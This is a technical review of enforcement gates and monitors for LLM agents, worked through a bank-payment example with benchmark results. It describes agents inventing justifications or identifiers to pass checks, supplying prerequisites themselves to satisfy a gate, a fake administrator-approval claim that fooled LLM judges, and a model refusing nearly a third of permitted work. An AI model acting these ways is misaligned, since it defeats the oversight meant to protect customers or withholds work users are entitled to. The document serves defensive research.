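Running the check first relies least on the model, but the application needs the payment details in advance. It has them when the customer has opened an invoice in the bank's app, but not when the customer types a name and an amount into a chat. The payment tool should also take no arguments from the model. Otherwise the application could screen Halden Marine, and the model could pay someone else.

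Building the check into the action follows advice from OpenAI, which tells developers to combine functions that they always call in sequence. In its example, `mark_location()` always follows `query_location()`, so the marking belongs inside the query function. For the bank, the combined function is:

```python
def send_payment(payee, amount):
    if screening_service.check(payee, amount) != "clear":
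        return "not paid: screening not clear"
    return bank.transfer(payee, amount)
```

The screening and the transfer use the same two variables, so the model can't screen one company and pay another, or change the amount after screening. The screening result is at most seconds old, and the application doesn't have to keep records for the gate. The model no longer makes a separate screening call that it could omit.

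The model also can't use the screening result to decide whether to pay. That doesn't matter much if the result is only "clear", but it does if the service also returns a comment such as "account opened last week". The function could refuse to pay when it receives such a comment, or the bank could also keep a separate screening tool for the model. A function call is also poorly suited to a check that takes hours, such as a review by a colleague.

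A gate with records suits those longer checks, because the screening and the payment can happen days apart and in different systems. It can also require several checks in a particular order. However, developers have to write every matching condition, and forgetting one reopens a gap. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes a rule that lets an agent open a customer's order only if an earlier lookup identified the order's owner.

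The token design moves the decision to release money from the application to the payment service. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The screening service could issue such a ticket as a token for one payee, one amount and one use, with an expiry time. The payment can't go ahead without this token, whereas it could without a signed receipt kept for an auditor. When several applications share the payment service, a mistake in one application's gate can't release money by itself. The model may miscopy a token that passes through its context, but the worst result is a refused payment, which the application can avoid by attaching the token itself.

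The combined function is the best starting point for the Halden Marine payment because the screening is quick and automatic, and the whole rule fits in three lines. The bank would need records or tokens only if it added slower checks or let other systems make payments.

### What a working gate can still let through

All four designs enforce the rule the developer wrote, which may not be the rule the bank needed. The gate above would allow payment of the genuine Halden Marine invoice to the new account, because it checks only the payee and the amount. *Trident* covers this case by requiring the account for a payment to come from a trusted vendor record, so its monitor rejects an account number that an agent took from an email.

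The bank might also limit each supplier payment to €20,000. A model could then pay €81,400 in five instalments, each screened separately and cleared. To prevent this, the gate needs to keep a running total for each payee. Ray gives a similar rule, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, and shows that a gate can enforce it with a counter.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues point out that "the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule," and developers can need several attempts to write rules that cover what they intended. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent has to send Alice the public fields of a confidential report. The original rules required a public text and Alice's address, but they would have allowed unrelated public text. The researchers added a rule that the text had to come from the tool that selects the public fields. An attacker's text could still pass if the agent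 ran it through that tool first, so they also needed a rule about where the tool's input came from.

Loosening a rule can go wrong too. Suppose an agent may delete file A and file B once each, and the monitor tries the permission for B before the permission for A. If a developer widens the permission for B to cover either file, deleting A uses it up. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A again. If a request passes a basic policy but no rule covers it, *Trident* asks the user. It doesn't ask a language model to write a new rule during the task, because the agent could then influence the policy.

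A gate is also only as reliable as the check it enforces. If the bank's fraud list is a week old, the gate will enforce out-of-date results. The problem is worse when the check requires judgement. A program can compare two amounts exactly, but a language model that decides whether an invoice looks suspicious will sometimes be wrong. Ray tested a judge with 3 billion parameters that decided which calls an agent could make. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the judge blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In another test, Ray added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the request. For 8 of 11 judges, the rate of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

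Stronger judges would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the gate can't correct mistakes made by a judge or a human reviewer. The monitor in *Agenra* checks that an approval exists and that nobody has used it, but not whether the reviewer was right to give it. The advantage of the gate is that the bank can test the check without also testing whether the model will follow its result.

The gate still can't stop a payment that doesn't go through it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that a rule about sending has to cover every one. Likewise, a second payment tool, a general-purpose tool with access to the same system, or another application with the same credentials could bypass a gate inside `send_payment`. The developer should therefore put the gate as close to the transfer as possible, ideally in the payment service, and give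 the credentials for moving money only to the component that contains the gate.

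## How enforcement layers perform in tests

A payment gate blocks payments to unscreened payees, but the customer also wants the invoice paid. After a refusal, the assistant might run the screening and try again, or repeat the same request until it runs out of turns. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups put enforcement layers around agents and measured how often the agents followed the rules and how often they still finished the task.

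### Gates in front of permissive tools

The airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, are well suited to testing enforcement layers because the booking tools enforce little of the airline's policy. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a reservation even if the fare rules forbid it. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested GPT-4o-mini on these tasks and found that 78% of the model's failures were silent wrong states, in which the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

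The researchers then put four short functions in front of the tools. Each function receives the proposed call and the current database, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The functions can read the database but not change it, and they don't call a language model. One checks whether policy permits a cancellation, one checks baggage charges, one rejects changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to have read a record before changing it. If a function rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the model reads the reason instead of a result.

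| Test | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 750 new runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tasks passed in all five runs | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Most of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Success on the other 24 tasks rose by 5 points, which could be chance. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and it has not been replicated.

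Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. It rejected 161 calls, none of which appear in the benchmark's correct solutions. The baggage gate rejected 42 calls, including 40 that do appear in them. The researchers also removed one gate at a time from a set of five. Success fell by 2 points without the cancellation gate, but rose by 3 to 6 points without any one of the others. A bank would therefore need to check samples of both refusals and payments.

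The cancellation gate helped most when the customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so at most once in 16. The gate checks the booking record, so the customer's false claims don't affect its decision. But a gate can't make the agent find another way to complete a task. In a different task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs.

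Gates add little where the tools already enforce the policy. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing. Adding gates to eight of these tasks changed the success rate from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Catching the call while the model writes it

Kamath and colleagues apply the rules earlier, as the model generates the call. Their system, Agent-C, has a rule language with terms such as "before", "after" and "for all". The bank's rule would look roughly like this:

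```
before(
  send_payment(payee=p, amount=a), True,
  s: screen_payee(payee=q, amount=b),
  p == q && a == b && output(s) == "clear"
)
```

The first line after `before` describes the call the rule restricts, and `True` means the rule applies to every such call. The remaining lines require an earlier screening of the same payee and amount that returned "clear". As written, one screening would cover any number of identical payments. The language also allows conditions that look up the bank's own records, so the developer could add one to prevent this.

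Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true, then tests whether a run that includes the proposed call could still satisfy the rules. If it couldn't and the model is open, Agent-C discards the tokens back to the function name and generates the call again. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this needs, so with their models Agent-C discards the call and sends the whole prompt again. Agent-C adds an error message with possible reasons to the model's context only when the attempts run out, so the model usually gets no refusal.

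Kamath and colleagues used all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also kept to the rules:

| Model and domain | Kept to the rules, unrestricted | Completed, unrestricted | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
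| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Every run with Agent-C kept to the rules, as expected, because Agent-C prevents any call that breaks a rule from running. The completion figures are more informative, although some of Qwen's gain may come from runs that would have finished without Agent-C but broken a rule on the way. In 17 further retail tasks, the user tried to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method. Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules and completed the harmful task in 29.4% of unrestricted runs and in none of the runs with Agent-C.

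Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C regenerated output by backing up within the call, and 36.5% when Agent-C sent the prompt again. The model broke no rules with either method. With the checks, Qwen3-32B took 44% longer on ordinary tasks than it did unrestricted.

Agent-C can't make the model take a step it leaves out. If the model tries to finish without making a required later call, Agent-C can only end the run in an error state. Schneider described this limit on liveness rules.

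### Stop, block or warn

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares different responses to the same violation. Its rules use linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. For example, `G(search → F cite)` means a citation must eventually follow every search. Before each tool call runs, the software adds the call to the trace and checks the rules that an unfinished run can already break. It checks rules about what must eventually happen only when the run ends.

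A developer could easily write a rule in this language that is too weak. For example, `Before(screen_payee, send_payment)` compares only the first call of each tool, although it looks like the bank's requirement. If the assistant screens Halden Marine, pays it, and then pays Orrin Freight without screening it, the trace still satisfies the rule. The bank would need a rule that covers each payee separately.

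AgentLTL offers three ways to block a call. A hard stop ends the run at once. A soft block returns an error and lets the model try again, but ends the run after repeated violations. An overridable warning blocks the call, but if the model's next call is identical, the software treats it as a deliberate override and executes it.

Elkoussy and Perez tested the soft block and the warning on seven models, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The hard stop was not one of the settings. The tasks involve loops, branches and lists, with arithmetic tools that have uninformative names such as `tool_a`. The score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, so it gives credit for partial compliance:

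| Model | No enforcement | Overridable warning | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The warning raised the score for five models, and the soft block lowered it for three. Ending a run early leaves required calls unmade, which the score counts as violations, so a low score under the soft block doesn't mean that more forbidden calls ran. For the bank, a run that ends early leaves an invoice unpaid, which someone can fix the next morning.

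Models rarely repeated a call after it was blocked, but the bank still couldn't use the overridable warning, because repeating the same `send_payment` call would send the money. The airline gates have a similar weakness, since a call goes ahead if the gate's code crashes. That design keeps bugs in the gates from spoiling an experiment, but a payment gate should block the call when it crashes.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score as a reward to train Qwen3-4B. On two task patterns excluded from training, the model's share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Developers could therefore use the same rules to train a model to commit fewer violations and to block those that remain.

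### Refusals that suggest the next call

A refusal is more useful if it contains a call that the agent can make instead. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built such a system, having earlier found in *MANTRA* that agents mostly fail by leaving out required calls. If the bank's assistant requested a payment too early, MENTOR's message would look something like this:

```
Blocked send_payment(payee="Halden Marine", amount=18400).
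Rule: Screen each payee before paying.
First: screen_payee(payee="Halden Marine", amount=18400)
```

To prepare MENTOR, Claude Opus 5 translates the company's manual into two kinds of formal rules. Temporal rules cover the order of calls and the duties the agent must complete, and argument constraints specify the permitted values. Software then models the run as a game between the agent and its environment. For each position, it works out which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would help complete an unfinished duty. When an argument is wrong, a solver looks for a permitted value. For example, if a traveller isn't entitled to business class, MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy.

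MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, up to a limit on the number of calls. With open models, it can also intervene during generation by masking tokens that lead only to forbidden calls and raising the probability of tokens that lead to useful ones.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. These are some of the results with text messages alone:

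| Model | Tasks | No shield | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | airline | 34% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | retail | 21% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | airline | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | banking | 82% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | banking | 0% | 76% |

The standard errors are as large as 8 points, so Haiku's small gain on the retail tasks could be due to chance, but Llama's gain is too large for that.

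Agents often got stuck when a guard blocked a call without suggesting an alternative. In one task, the customer asks for a business-class flight that the manual doesn't allow. AgentSpec, a system with hand-written rules, blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and five runs ended with no flight booked. On another task, DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, misread when the agent needs the customer's confirmation and blocked 50 calls in a row from Gemma 4, including harmless lookups.

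An agent can also learn from a refusal what to make up. In the business-class task, the booking tool's rejection message states that the traveller needs an urgent business reason, and agents without a shield often invented one. MENTOR mostly avoided this by suggesting economy, and it blocked the invented reason in the one run where the agent still wrote one. The bank would run the same risk if its gate returned "identity not verified" and the model could fill in that field itself.

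### Language models inside the check

MENTOR's solver is exact, but some of the facts it needs are in prose. A second language model, the labeller, turns the user's request into structured data and assigns each free-text tool result a label from a fixed list. For example, if a tool reports that two cities are 700 km apart, the label is "500 km or more".

The labeller weakens the formal guarantee because the exact reasoning relies on its labels. If the labels are right, no executed call breaks the formal rules. But suppose the bank's screening service returned a paragraph saying it had found no exact match but a similar name was on the fraud list. If the labeller recorded this as "clear", the payment would satisfy every rule. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the labeller makes the shield's behavior more variable. In their tests, open models labelled poorly, though one improved after fine-tuning,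 and GPT-4.1-mini did well enough. The bank's actual screening tool returns one of three fixed values, so its screening rule needs no labeller.

Translating the manual into rules is another weak point. The rules are revised repeatedly against test traces written by a language model, but matching those traces doesn't prove that the rules capture everything in the manual.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that leaves the whole decision to a language model. The same model plans, proposes each action and, with a different prompt, verifies the action before it runs. In one version, the verifier's prompt includes the company's policy. When the verifier rejects an action, the model reads the criticism and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the software accepts the last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, but a payment system can't have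 such a rule.

They tested two small models on τ-bench in 2,970 episodes and separated safe successes, in which the agent broke no rules, from all successes:

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, policy verifier | Safe success, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
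| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier hardly changed either kind of success, although the planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax.

With more turns, the models completed more tasks, but few of them safely. GLM-4-9B with the policy verifier had completed 14.0% of airline tasks by turn 10 and 25.3% by turn 30, but few of those successes were safe. In a separate retail test with GPT-OSS-20B, success rose from 3.2% with a limit of 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, but did not rise further with 80. Safe success stayed near zero throughout.

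According to Sah and colleagues, the verifier caught 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant retail proposals, and the agents then failed to find a permitted alternative. That doesn't fit well with their audit, which found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of the model's retail episodes. In the episodes with a verifier, many of these must have got past it. In one episode without a verifier, the customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. Sah and colleagues suggest having code reject any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results, which requires no model judgement.

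The evidence that rejections derail agents is also weak. In episodes without tool errors, agents succeeded 18.7% of the time when the verifier rejected something and 21.3% when it rejected nothing. The gap was larger in episodes with tool errors, at 7.7% against 13.1%, but agents failed most episodes with or without a rejection. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated it.

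### Errors that satisfy every rule

A more capable agent behind an exact gate can still do the wrong thing. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) simulates projects in which a user assigns steps with prerequisites, cancels some and later mentions finished ones again. The agent should carry out each step once, when the user asks for it and its prerequisites are complete.

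The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied how the agent learned the state of the project. Under strict scoring of whole episodes, Qwen3-235B without thinking succeeded in 38% of episodes with only the conversation, 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with an instruction each turn, such as "blocked" or "already done", and 98% with both the instruction and a gate. In one run with the checklist, the model noted that a step was already marked as done and then did it again.

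The 98% score is mostly due to the gate, since a simple program with no memory that tried to carry out every request scored 99% behind the same gate. When the model could think on each turn, the instructions alone worked about as well as the gate.

The gate refuses a step if the user has cancelled it, if it is already done and the user hasn't asked for a repeat, or if a prerequisite is missing. On the next turn, the agent reads that the refused work didn't go through. But the gate doesn't check whether the user asked for the step. Suppose the user tells the agent to place an order before anyone has chosen a vendor. The agent should reply that this step is missing. Instead, it could do this:

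```
user asks for   place_order      (no vendor chosen yet)
agent calls     select_vendor    allowed: nothing has to come before it
agent calls     place_order      allowed: a vendor has been chosen
```

The order was premature when the user asked for it, but the agent supplies the missing prerequisite itself before the call reaches the gate, so every call satisfies the rule. The bank would face the same problem if it required a second person's approval for large payments and gave the assistant a tool that records approvals. The rule works only if the approval depends on something the model can't do.

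A stricter version of the gate also refuses any step that the user didn't request, using a language model to match each message to a step. That model was right at least 99.7% of the time on the simulated projects, where the requests were fairly explicit. On PM-Bench, a benchmark where the agent must recognise from free text when a task is due, enforcing the model's judgement made a 35-billion-parameter agent perform worse than it did with the conversation alone.

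### When the reported outcome is wrong

Gates also depend on what tools report. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes four problems. A tool call can time out after a payment has completed. A completed change may not be visible yet when software looks for it. An action with several parts can report success after finishing only some of them. An action can also fail because another process has changed the data since the agent last read it.

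The paper's wrapper checks whether an action has already happened. The result can be yes, no or unknown, and the wrapper retries only on "no". The check has to match the action's details, because a search for any payment to Halden Marine could find last month's payment.

Each attempt also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. The wrapper computes the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time interval. Two separate payments of the same amount within that interval could share a key, and the server would ignore the second. The bank could avoid this by including the invoice and instalment numbers in the key.

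The published algorithm has two gaps that matter for payments. It accepts a reported success without checking it, so a partly completed payment would count as done. If the state stays unknown, the algorithm eventually returns "failure", even though the money may have been sent. It would be safer to return "unknown" and hold further payments on that invoice until someone has investigated.

In 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite, the wrapper significantly reduced duplicate actions and left task success about the same. The comparison favored the wrapper, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

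### Blocking, advice and stronger models

The strongest results come from blocking forbidden calls. Agent-C and the airline gates block calls based on the trace or the database, so the block doesn't depend on how good the model is. Blocking should therefore work with any future model, as long as the rules are right and the facts they use are accurate.

The gains in task success come more from what happens after a refusal. The clearest evidence is the comparison between MENTOR and AgentSpec, because Anand and colleagues used the same translation process to write the rules for both. Gemma 4 passed all five runs on 16% of the retail tasks without a guard, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. MENTOR's advice probably explains much of the difference between the two guards, though MENTOR also has the labeller and stops agents from finishing early.

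The airline study can't separate the effect of rejecting a call from the effect of explaining why, because every rejection came with a reason. The researchers also didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Agent-C's results suggest that a reason isn't always necessary, since its models usually got another chance to generate the call without seeing a refusal.

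How much a stronger model gains depends on how often it breaks the rules. On the retail tasks, Agent-C added 28 points for Qwen3-32B but only 4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A larger model can gain more than a smaller one, though. A gate that Zhang and colleagues built from the τ²-bench airline policy raised success from 39% to 54% for a model with 235 billion parameters, but made no difference for one with 35 billion, which rarely broke the policy.

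The verifier tax is the result least likely to carry over to stronger models, because it comes from two small models that rarely completed a task safely under any conditions. Duplicate payments after a timeout would remain a risk, because the cause is in the network and even a stronger model can't tell whether a payment went through if it receives no response.

Some current models also refuse or defer work they are allowed to do, and a gate that only blocks calls can't fix that. In Zhao and Lin's authorisation tests, GPT-6.2 Astra seldom did anything prohibited but refused or deferred nearly a third of the permitted work. A message that names the next permitted call might help, but none of these studies tested it on a model that recent.
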